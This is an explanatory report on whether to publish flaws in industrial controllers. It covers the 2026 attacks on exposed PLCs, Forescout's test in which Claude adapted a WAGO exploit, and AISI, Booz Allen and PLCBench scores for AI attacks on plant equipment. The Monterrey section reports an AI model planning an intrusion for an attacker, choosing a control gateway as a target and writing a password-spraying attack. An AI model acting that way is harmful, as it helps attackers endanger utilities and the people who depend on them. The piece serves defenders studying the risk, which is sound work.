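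Two larger studies appeared in 2017, when governments were arguing over whether to keep flaws secret for espionage. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, examined a private stockpile of flaws gathered between 2002 and 2016. According to CyberScoop, they found that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw survived 6.9 years before someone discovered it, made it public and patched it.

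In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap. More than one party had reported 12.7% of the flaws they studied in widely used software, with shares ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. For these two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Researchers may have been using similar tools or following the same trends. It may also be only that quick patches left later researchers nothing to find, whereas a PLC flaw with no patch would stay available to them for decades.

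Neither figure applies easily to PLCs. The blogger hboeck objected that RAND could not have known its rediscovery rate, because that would have required access to all the secret flaws that others held. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the true rate was higher than RAND's. Herr and colleagues' figure could be too high for PLCs, since far more people search Chrome and Android for flaws than buy a PLC and take it apart.

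With those reservations, the table shows the chance that a flaw stays secret under each estimate, assuming a constant yearly chance of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues measured a share of flaws, not a yearly rate, so their row is only a rough guide. The last row is hypothetical.

| Basis | Chance of rediscovery each year | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
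| RAND's 14-year figure | 3.6% | 83% | 40% |
| RAND's one-year figure | 5.7% | 75% | 23% |
| Herr and colleagues' overall share | 12.7% | 51% | 3% |
| Ten times the rate in the first row | 31% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

By RAND's figures, a secret has a good chance of lasting five years, the time that passed in the Rockwell case. All of the estimates put its chance of lasting the 25 years or more that a controller may run below 50%.

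### What AI does to the rate

Both studies describe human researchers who worked a decade or more ago. Researchers could get an equivalent figure for AI by running several systems on the same products, then comparing the systems' findings with each other and with what people reported later. The likely direction of the change is easier to judge than its size.

Suppose a product contains 100 flaws and an outside team finds ten of them at random. The chance that it finds the one somebody else is hiding is 10%. If AI lets the team find 50, the chance rises to 50%. In real searches, though, everybody tends to find the easy flaws first, and two teams that use the same model may look in the same places. Both effects would increase the overlap for the flaws that a test of an AI system is most likely to find.

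The number of flaws in the product also matters. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint slide deck by Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017), notes that low rediscovery could mean that flaws are hard to find, or that they are so plentiful that people seldom find the same one. Ablon counted both as reasons for a government to keep a flaw, since disclosing one of very many flaws protects users only modestly. The second possibility is less comforting for a PLC tester, because if old firmware is full of flaws, an attacker with a good AI system may never find the withheld one but will probably find another that works as well.

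The Rockwell key is at the opposite extreme. A product has few mechanisms for authenticating a workstation, so anyone who studies how Logix controllers do it will eventually find the key. AI systems that search for flaws of this kind should find many of the same ones as each other and as people.

If the rate were ten times as high, long secrecy would be nearly useless, as the last row of the table shows, and the threshold at which publication does less harm would be lower. A short delay would still be useful, because a flaw would have a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days, compared with 99% at RAND's long-run rate. A tester could reasonably use those three months to let a vendor prepare a proxy or write clear instructions for the switch. Waiting several years for owners to replace their controllers would be much harder to justify.

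## The 2026 attacks on controllers exposed to the internet

Rediscovery matters only if attackers need a flaw they don't already have. In 2026, attackers reached plant controllers across the United States without using a newly found flaw, because owners or their contractors had left them exposed to the internet. In Mexico, another attacker used commercial AI models against a water utility but failed to get into its control system.

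| Attacks | Way in | Reported use of AI | Most serious effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7 controllers in the US, reported August 2026 | Exposed controllers, some with default or weak logins | Writing attack scripts | Reading and writing controller data |
| Iran-affiliated campaign in the US, from March 2026 | Exposed controllers, using the vendors' own software | None | Alarm and shutdown logic disabled |
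| US water utilities, from 27 July 2026 | Exposed controllers, many on cellular modems | None | Loss of pressure, flooding |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | The utility's office network | Planning, writing tools, analysing data | Failed logins at an industrial gateway |

No agency has reported that AI was used in the attacks that disrupted American plants, or that the attackers known to have used AI damaged any equipment. The year's events are therefore harder to interpret than some headlines suggested.

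### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500 product generations as targets. The S7-1500 generation includes models that handle safety functions. The attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

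The attackers find exposed controllers through public internet-scanning services, then use AI to write attack scripts from publicly available information. The scripts use an open-source library to communicate with S7 controllers and are disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working scripts, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the code.

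The agencies document reconnaissance and capability development, in which the attackers learn how their targets work and refine their methods against particular models of equipment. The advisory mentions injuries, wrecked machinery and disrupted production only as possible consequences.

The agencies also list write operations among the things attackers have done, which makes it hard to tell preparation from attack. A write might be a harmless test of access, or it might change a value that the control program uses. The agencies thought these writes could be preparation for later disruption. Most probing of industrial equipment does not include writes. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* cites measurements by Cato Networks, a security company, which counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to industrial devices in late 2025 and saw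 write attempts from only one machine. Those devices used a different protocol from the Siemens ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that writing to a controller is a more serious step than scanning for it.

The agencies referred to known vulnerabilities, poor configuration and weak logins. They did not name an attacker or a new flaw. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that when a reporter asked for more, several agencies passed the questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not reply in time.

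### Attackers with the vendors' own software

The Iran-affiliated campaign did more damage, though its methods were less inventive. The FBI and its partners first described it on 7 April, when the known targets were Rockwell controllers. On 22 July they extended the warning to Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers, and possibly other makes. The attackers installed each vendor's programming software on rented servers, connected to exposed controllers and copied the control programs. They then altered or deleted parts of those programs and changed the readings on operators' screens.

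At one American site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the downstream process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The FBI found that changes like this had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone in the control room noticing. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations.

In April the agencies referred owners to Rockwell's 2021 advisory on its key flaw. In July they dropped the reference and said their warning did not highlight a "new vulnerability". Investigators may have decided the flaw was irrelevant, or they may have wanted more general advice once the campaign covered three vendors.

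It is also unclear how much passwords mattered. The agencies tell owners to replace default passwords, but don't list them among the attack methods they saw. They describe the controllers as misconfigured, which could mean a default password, a weak one or none. The Siemens advisory does list default or minimal logins among the weaknesses attackers used.

### The water utilities

A separate wave of intrusions began on 27 July, five days after the wider warning. Within three days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control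 it.

The attacks were crude, but they had physical effects. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA (2026) reported that the attacks led to boil-water notices. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* found no confirmed widespread contamination.

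The number of states reporting attacks grew quickly, reaching at least 12 by early August, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The article reported that officials suspected Iran-backed hackers, although the FBI and EPA had named nobody. Minnesota alone confirmed malicious activity at more than 30 community systems. Later that month, *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that over 100 exposed systems had been hit in July. Many of their controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between.

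An attacker doesn't need to know much about water treatment to lock operators out of a controller. These attackers didn't need the Rockwell key either, because the flaw does not affect MicroLogix controllers. As part of the attack, they turned on password protection, which suggests that at least some owners had left it off.

Project Basecamp's volunteers broke into the MicroLogix, among other controllers, in 2012. Changing a controller's address or password is an ordinary engineering function, so the 2026 attackers did not need Basecamp's tools to do it. This weakens an argument that supporters of withholding could make, that attackers were bound to reach this old equipment once people had publicized its weaknesses.

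### How far AI took an attacker in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. One target was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit, the company that uncovered the campaign, asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to develop and deploy tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

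Claude wrote the 17,000-line main program and revised it during the intrusion as the attacker reported what had worked. The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and looking for data to steal. Claude then identified an industrial gateway, which connects the office network to the control equipment, as a valuable target. When the attacker told it to attack the gateway, Claude produced a password-spraying attack, which tries common passwords across many accounts. The attack failed because the utility's passwords were good enough. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

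The attacker did not get into the control system. The more worrying result is that a model led the attacker to control equipment they had not been looking for. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had found the equipment and begun developing plausible ways into it "without prior ICS/OT specific context".

Help Net Security argues that such help gives attackers the understanding of the plant that they have usually lacked. Two other incidents in the same article show why that understanding matters. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced refrigeration valves open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. In ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, the part meant to raise chlorine levels was unfinished, and a programming error made the malware delete itself before it reached that part.

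The Monterrey evidence does not fully support the argument. Claude showed the general knowledge of industrial systems needed to recognise a gateway on a network, but wrecking a compressor takes knowledge of refrigeration. A model that knows refrigeration might well supply that too, but this attacker never got far enough to test it. Wightman predicted in 2012 that early attackers would lack plant knowledge and mostly do clumsy things, which fits ZionSiphon well but the food plant case poorly.

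### Old information that AI makes easier to use

The Siemens campaign is the best real-world evidence for withholding. Public information about S7 controllers accumulated for years, but using it took some skill. AI then reduced the skill required while the controllers were still running. Anyone who publishes a flaw in equipment with a 25-year life therefore has to consider people who can't use the information today but could with a model released in 2035. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone can widen long after publication.

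Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also thought that attackers could cause damage with little effort once they had done their reconnaissance. Frenos sells protection against such attacks. His second claim is doubtful where damage depends on knowing a particular process, but at the water utilities changing a few settings was enough to cause damage.

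If Proctor is right about expertise, the common compromise of publishing a flaw report but not the exploit code also gives less protection than it seems to. A less skilled attacker could have an AI system write the code from the report, so withholding the code might delay them by hours or days, where it once might have stopped them altogether.

How much protection the compromise has lost depends on the flaw. It is fairly easy to write a script around a library that can already communicate with the controller, as the attackers did here. A model has much more to work out when the flaw is a subtle programming error that an advisory describes in two sentences. The agencies did not distinguish between these cases, and their general claim about expertise could be right for the first and exaggerated for the second.

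It is also unclear what anyone could have withheld to prevent the Siemens campaign. The attackers used known flaws, weak logins and a public library, all of which were available before the campaign began. If an AI developer had kept a new S7 finding secret in 2025, the attackers would still have had every tool the agencies describe. At most, the campaign supports more caution about future findings.

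### Exposure and the decision to warn

Attackers in all three American campaigns searched for controllers they could reach from the internet. A correctly configured gateway would have blocked most of what the agencies describe, whatever flaws the controllers had. This evidence suggests that exposure was the decisive weakness, and it shows no sign that the attackers relied on secret knowledge.

New flaws can still do harm. Attackers start with easy targets, and investigators are more likely to notice a town losing water pressure than a quiet intruder on a private network. As owners disconnect controllers from the internet, the remaining attackers will have to get past better defences, and an undisclosed flaw will be more useful to them. The 2026 attacks are evidence mainly about the thousands of controllers that have no such defences.

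The agencies also decided that owners were better off with a public warning. They released the advisories without restrictions on sharing, unlike the technical account of Aurora. They described the targets, the attackers' methods and the signs of an intrusion, but left out the scripts. In CISA (2026), the press release for the July update, the FBI's Brett Leatherman called sharing "timely, actionable intelligence" a critical part of the bureau's work. WaterISAC, an information-sharing centre for water utilities, passed the Siemens warning on to them a day later in *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

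Public release had an advantage over a private briefing here, because many of the people who needed the warning did not know it concerned them. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA noted that an integrator or service provider may have remote access to a controller that the owner does not realise is exposed, and asked owners to forward the advisory to those firms.

Still, the agencies' decision to publish is weaker support for publishing AI test results than it may appear. These attackers already had the methods that the agencies described, so publication gave them little. But a flaw that an AI system has just found in a laboratory may be known to nobody else. The decision fits the premise that secrecy is worth little once attackers know of a flaw, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether to publish flaws they may not know about.

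The warnings also did not protect everyone. The agencies told owners to disconnect PLCs from the internet in April and again in July. Days later, attackers found many exposed controllers at water utilities. Some owners may have ignored the advice, but others could not easily have followed it. CISA found that the attackers were reaching cellular modems that routine scans could miss. Operators, vendors or integrators had installed these modems, sometimes without documenting them, so even utilities with mature security teams needed to check for them.

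This suggests that in the model of secrecy and publication, M, the share of devices that owners remove or shield each year after publication, depends partly on whether owners can find their own equipment. CISA published instructions for finding it on 21 August. These may have helped more than another description of the danger would have, but they came almost four weeks after the water intrusions began.

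### What CISA advised about AI agents

On 30 November CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names ARTEX, PentAGI and three other tools that use language-model agents to carry out stages of an intrusion, not only to write scripts. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. It did not say whether attackers reached a control system in any of these incidents. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

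CISA's central judgement was that these tools let attackers work faster, against more organizations and by more routes, but do not change their tactics or the flaws they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went a little further and thought the tools added no capability that a typical attacker lacked, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultant's commentary on the alert.

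That seems to conflict with the August warning, in which CISA and its partners said AI was sharply reducing the expertise needed to attack industrial systems. Both statements could be true. A typical intruder on office networks has had ready-made tools for years, but far fewer people know how to communicate with a PLC, so AI may help attackers more in a plant than elsewhere. If so, the claim that agents only speed up familiar attacks is less reassuring for industrial equipment, because attackers' unfamiliarity with it has given it some protection.

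CISA advised owners to take assets off the internet where possible and to use compensating controls where it was not. It also urged them to patch promptly or, if they could not, to consider removing the asset or adding compensating controls. A utility can't remove the controller that runs a town's only pump, so in practice it would have to rely on such controls.

In the Ampyx Cyber commentary, Patrick Miller argues that plants have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, and that the only timeline an owner controls is how long equipment stays exposed. His firm advises plant owners, but the year's attacks largely support his argument. An owner whose contractor installed an undocumented modem, though, has somewhat less control than he suggests. The FBI also noted that some service providers depend on internet connections to monitor and maintain equipment, so disconnecting a remote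 station may mean paying for a secure gateway or sending someone to the site.

The FBI and EPA also recommended two measures to water utilities that help even if the shielding fails or the vendor has stopped making patches. The first is to practise running the plant by hand. The harm in July depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. The second is to replace or isolate equipment that vendors no longer support or, if that has to wait, to set a firm date for retiring it.

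## Forescout's published test of Claude on a WAGO controller

CISA has described few details of the AI-assisted intrusions behind its November advice, but Forescout has published a laboratory case that includes the cost and running time. In September 2026 it reported that its researchers, working with Anthropic's Claude, had adapted an attack on one WAGO controller to work on a related model. The attack let them run their own code on the device without a password. The work required an expert's help and more than $500 in usage fees, and it eventually ruined a controller.

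Forescout named a controller that WAGO no longer sells and explained how an AI system had helped break into it. Few published findings are closer to the kind that some people would rather withhold.

### How the test worked

The flaw, CVE-2021-31886, is in the file-transfer (FTP) server of Nucleus, an operating system for small devices that dates from 1993 and now belongs to Siemens. The server doesn't properly check the length of a username, so an overlong one can overwrite neighbouring memory and give an attacker control of the device. Dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues made the flaw public in 2021 in *NUCLEUS:13*, where they rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 and demonstrated it on a WAGO 750-852. Their attack rewrote a page on the controller's built-in website.

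Forescout ran the new test on the 750-831, a similar model made for building systems such as heating and ventilation. The old exploit relied on memory locations specific to the 750-852, so it needed reworking. The researchers gave Claude that exploit, a copy of the 750-831's firmware and a real controller to attack. Claude could run analysis software, test its own code and ask for help. Claude had no source code, and nobody could watch the controller's memory while an attack ran.

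The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one session, Claude misread the vulnerable function and produced an exploit that didn't work, but its notes helped in the next session. With some steering, Claude then crashed the controller.

Running code on the controller was much harder. Claude followed false leads, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could process at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, and gave it the exact location of the overflow in the firmware. Claude and a researcher then studied individual functions together. Claude worked out that the controller was erasing the attack code before it could run, and found a way to prevent this. Twelve minutes after a do-nothing test program first ran, Claude had two working payloads, each of which made the controller send a harmless message over the network.

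This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74. Those figures exclude the earlier sessions, the hardware and the researcher's pay.

The researchers next asked Opus 4.6 to turn the payloads into an implant that would let an attacker keep control of the device. One of its attempts wrote to the controller's permanent memory and destroyed it. This would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, but might not be if the goal were to stop a hospital's ventilation.

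Forescout conceded that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit without AI in less time, for less money and without damaging the controller, writing, "That is true right now." The comparison is an opinion, because nobody timed a person doing the same job. The researcher was unusually well prepared, since Forescout had helped find the flaw and already had a working exploit. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". A less experienced attacker would have more to gain from Claude, but might fail to notice when it was wrong.

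### Whether the 750-831 has a fix

An owner could easily conclude that no update exists for the 750-831. CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2021), a German industrial security team's advisory for the vendor, lists the controller among eight models for which no update was available. The advisory tells owners to isolate these devices, disable or block FTP, and check back regularly for news. CERT@VDE published it on 16 November 2021 and had not revised it by early December 2026. According to WAGO's data sheet, *Controller BACnet/IP* (2026), the company stopped selling the controller in December 2019 and ended service and repair four weeks after the advisory appeared.

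The data sheet also lists a newer firmware, version 17, dated 4 September 2024. It doesn't list the flaws this version fixes, but CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2022) gives a beta of version 17, planned for early 2023, as the remedy for a later flaw in the same FTP server. A 2023 notice in GCVE's database of flaws lists the firmware as available for the 750-852, but only "after BACnet certification" for the 750-831. BACnet is a standard that lets building equipment from different makers work together. Certification therefore seems to have delayed the firmware for the 750-831.

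Version 17 probably fixes the older flaw too, since WAGO produced it partly to repair the same server, but no WAGO document seems to confirm this. If version 17 does fix it, the flaw is no longer a forever-day, although owners waited almost three years for the finished firmware. Anyone who followed WAGO's instruction to keep checking the 2021 advisory would not have learned of version 17 there, and Forescout's recommendations don't mention it either.

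Many owners have probably not installed it, judging by the update rates Dodson and colleagues measured, which were low even for building controllers. An owner can instead turn off the FTP server in the controller's web settings. This is free, but it removes a convenient way to copy files to and from the controller's memory card.

Nobody seems to have counted how many 750-831 controllers remain exposed to the internet. In August 2021 dos Santos and colleagues found more than 2,200 exposed devices of all makes that showed signs of running Nucleus. Two years later Forescout found between 2,000 and 4,000 exposed WAGO 750 controllers and Schneider Electric power meters combined, according to KBI.Media's *OT:ICEFALL*. The 750-831 is a single discontinued model and probably accounts for a few hundred of these at most, though more will be on private networks.

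There is slight evidence that publicity reduces exposure. Dos Santos and colleagues had run the same searches for an earlier project on Nucleus and similar software, published in April 2021. By August, the number of exposed Nucleus FTP servers had fallen by 13%, and the number of devices openly identifying the operating system had fallen by 25%. They credited their own disclosure, but they had no comparison group, and owners disconnect equipment for many reasons. Private reporting seems to have done less. Jotup's *Forescout Research Elevates Warnings*, a reprinted press release, describes Forescout re-examining exposed WAGO and Schneider Electric controllers a year after it reported some of them to CISA. According to its headline, threats to such equipment "go ignored".

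### What Forescout published and what it left out

Forescout named the controller and its firmware version, quoted several short prompts and included screenshots of Claude's analysis. It explained why the early attempts failed and how Claude got round the problem, in enough detail for a specialist to follow. It left out the full exploit code for the 750-831 and the complete transcripts but, unlike Zhou and colleagues with PLCBench, gave no reason.

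| What Forescout published | Use to an attacker | Use to an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model and firmware version | Confirmation that a model on the 2021 list is exploitable | The same confirmation, and a reason to act on the 2021 advice |
| Cost, time and the researcher's part | A rough budget, which may put some people off | Help in judging how urgent the risk is |
| Short prompts | Almost none | None |
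| Why early attempts failed, and the way round it | Could save hours of expert work | Little, though a security firm could use it to improve detection |
| How the test destroyed the controller | A mistake to avoid, or an idea for sabotage | A reason to keep a spare |
| Advice to restrict FTP and reduce exposure | None | The most useful item, though WAGO gave the same advice in 2021 |

Leaving out the code probably did little to protect owners. Claude spent most of the final session working out why the attack code kept disappearing, then wrote the payloads in minutes. Forescout therefore published the solution to the hard part and withheld code that a capable model can write quickly. An attacker would still have to work out the memory locations for the 750-831 and build on an exploit for the 750-852. But the 2021 report had already printed some of that exploit's code, and Tenable judged at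 the time that the report contained enough detail to exploit this flaw.

Forescout had a reason to go into detail. Its main claim was that AI could do this work only with a lot of human help, and readers need to know where the help came in to judge that claim. But Forescout could have left out the solution, with almost no loss to owners, and still told readers that the controller was erasing the attack code and that Claude needed a researcher's help to find out why.

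The report also mentions a possible second flaw. When the researchers first asked Sonnet 4.6 to find the overflow, it pointed to a different problem in the FTP server, which they thought might be new and set aside to investigate separately. The report describes roughly which part of the program to examine but doesn't say whether they had told WAGO. The argument for withholding is strongest for information like this, which shows attackers where to look for a flaw that may have no patch and gives owners only another reason to turn off FTP.

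Forescout has been more careful with new flaws before. In 2022 it told Schneider Electric about two flaws in the company's Modicon controllers, one in April and one in July, and kept them out of its OT:ICEFALL results at Schneider Electric's request. Schneider Electric published advisories in January 2023, and *Deep Lateral Movement in OT Networks* (Wetzels, 2023) described the flaws in full a month later.

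### One flaw in many products

The flaw affects more than the 750-831 because controller makers use the same third-party components. The CERT@VDE advisory from 2021 lists ten WAGO product lines with this FTP flaw, and its description of the flaw also names several families of Siemens building controllers. Dos Santos and colleagues searched the networks of Forescout's customers and found nearly 5,500 devices from 16 vendors that appeared to run Nucleus, most often in healthcare.

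The flaw spread partly because someone had fixed it quietly. Dos Santos and colleagues found that newer versions of Nucleus already contained the repair, but nobody had issued a public identifier for the flaw, and WAGO's current firmware in 2021 still had it. A company that builds a controller around an old version of a component has little reason to update that component if it doesn't know the newer version fixes a serious flaw. Secrecy in this case hid the flaw from manufacturers as well as owners. Publication helped the manufacturers only slowly because, as Tenable pointed out, each one then had to prepare its own update.

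Even after an exploit was published, owners had some protection because memory locations vary between controller models, and often between firmware versions. Someone with specialist skills had to adapt the exploit each time, which was seldom worth doing for a discontinued building controller.

Forescout's figures allow a rough estimate of what that protection is now worth. WAGO's advisory lists eight product lines with the flaw besides the two models Forescout attacked. At $535.74 each, adapting the exploit to all eight would cost about $4,300 in fees and take 68 hours of sessions. Later adaptations might go faster if the controllers erase attack code in the same way, or slower if each has its own obstacle. The attacker might also ruin a few devices. A criminal group or a government could easily afford the fees. Experts who can keep the model on course are still scarce, and one would have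 to be there for much of the 68 hours.

Crashing a controller takes much less effort than running code on it. Dos Santos and colleagues noted in 2021 that the same crash attack works against several targets, which makes it easy for criminals to package and sell. They contrasted this with changing how a particular building operates, which requires knowledge of that building. In the 2026 test, Claude crashed the 750-831 before the expensive final stage began. Withholding the method for running code therefore does little to protect an owner whose main worry is that the controller will stop.

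A larger case began on 2 December 2026, when Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) announced about 40 flaws in CODESYS, the component in which Digital Bond described a backdoor in 2012. The worst lets an attacker run code on a controller without logging in. Limes Security published a tracker of affected vendors with its advisory. Attackers can use the tracker to decide which product to try next, but it is especially useful for a shared component, because owners often don't know whose software is inside their controllers and have no other easy way to find out.

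### How far the result has aged

Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were already available when Forescout published. Its report mentions Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which were already finding large numbers of flaws, and AI companies have released stronger models since. The result is best read as a minimum for what AI can do with a controller like this. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a newer model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

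An easier target can reduce the cost far more than the passage of a few months. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, October 2026) describes using Sonnet 4.6, the model that had struggled with the WAGO controller, to reproduce three known flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller. The work took 28 minutes and cost about $6, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of Forescout's final stage, and gave full control of a laboratory device. The model started with only the flaws' public identifiers and categories, the firmware from Danfoss's website and some analysis tools. Two of the three flaws let an attacker bypass the login and run operating-system commands, which is much simpler than placing code in exactly the right part of memory.

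This model also needed help. It confidently pursued a wrong explanation of the login flaw until Zaltzman redirected it and gave it a better tool. Zaltzman works for Claroty, whose team had found the flaws, and so was well placed to spot the mistake. Claroty and Forescout both sell protection for industrial equipment and benefit when owners take such attacks seriously, although Forescout's emphasis on how badly the process went makes its account more believable.

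Forescout's comparison with a human researcher will probably go out of date first. A model that needed half as many corrections would save expert time and fees, and Forescout expects both to fall. But some of the difficulty comes from the hardware. An attacker who doesn't own a 750-831 has to experiment on the victim's, and the owner may notice the repeated crashes that failed attempts cause. Attackers can avoid this by buying a second-hand unit.

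In the 2023 report, Wetzels used the WAGO exploit as the first step in a laboratory attack that went through a Schneider Electric controller to the safety system of a movable bridge. Forescout told owners at the time that such attacks "should likely not be near the top of your priority list" because they took so much skill. It now thinks owners should reconsider that priority. Owners with exposed controllers should still disconnect those first, but for those who have already done so, a flaw that seemed too difficult to exploit in 2023 is worth reassessing.

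## Published scores from AI attack tests on simulated and laboratory plants

Forescout named the controller Claude attacked and explained how the attack got past its hardest obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes much less about its attack tests. It reports how far a model got, and sometimes what the attempt cost, without naming a flaw in any product. The argument for withholding findings barely applies to a score alone. But testers usually publish other details with the score, and some of these are more useful to attackers or owners than the score.

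### Cooling Tower

AISI runs its longer tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have arranged a chain of weaknesses from a point of entry to a final goal. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The AI model starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can attack the control equipment. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

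*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported the first results in March 2026, comparing seven models released over eighteen months. On Cooling Tower, the newest averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 completed steps, and no attempt completed more than three. Progress was clearer on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With the same budget, GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 completed steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8.

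The budget is a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no extra skill from the tester. A score therefore depends partly on the token budget the tester chose. An attacker can easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

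In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the range's IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, according to The Decoder. The IT systems in front of the industrial equipment stopped both models, but a plant owner could easily misread the failures as evidence that AI struggles with the equipment itself.

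In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But it does show that a model can improve considerably between versions that share a name.

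AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Despite its name, Zero Energy is a corporate network. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run as 5 hours 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do as well.

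This result matters for plants because earlier models got stuck on the IT steps of Cooling Tower. A model that can break into a more secure corporate network would probably get through those steps, so three in ten is best read as a minimum for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Tests that included real controllers

Cooling Tower is a simulation, but in October 2026 the US consultancy Booz Allen reported a test on physical equipment at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stand-in for a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers told the models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no code, engineering documents or advice on industrial systems. The models met all eight objectives. In the last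 test, a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to stop for human approval before anything physical happened.

In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control network in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure. A typical run may have taken longer. Despite the score of eight out of eight, a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop. AISI's three out of ten counts complete attempts, whereas Booz Allen's figure counts objectives met, so the two are not comparable.

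The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Booz Allen's result therefore mainly concerns equipment that is insecure by design or badly configured. The models' main advantage was speed, since a single run combined work that Pogorelec says used to take several specialists days.

PLCBench, the August 2026 test on real PLCs running simulated processes, starts the AI agent closer to the equipment. The test gives the agent the controller's address, an explanation of what the process does, the harmful state to cause, and public software for communicating with PLCs. The agent must work out which protocol the controller uses and which of the controller's stored values affect the process.

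Zhou and colleagues tested models from five families on four controllers, each paired with four processes. Of 240 attempts, 75 (31.3%) achieved and sustained the harmful state, and every pairing of controller and process had at least one success. In 98 of the failed attempts, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not sustain the harm. The other five failed between these two stages. Once an agent could read valid data, it nearly always changed a value that affected the process, and it sustained the harmful state in slightly more than half of those attempts.

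The overall score of 31.3% does not show this pattern, which is more useful to a defender than the score. Agents that could see more of the process also did better. After changing a relevant value, 64.0% of them reached the objective, compared with 44.2% of agents that could see less. An owner could reasonably conclude that live process data deserves protection too, even where an intruder can only read it.

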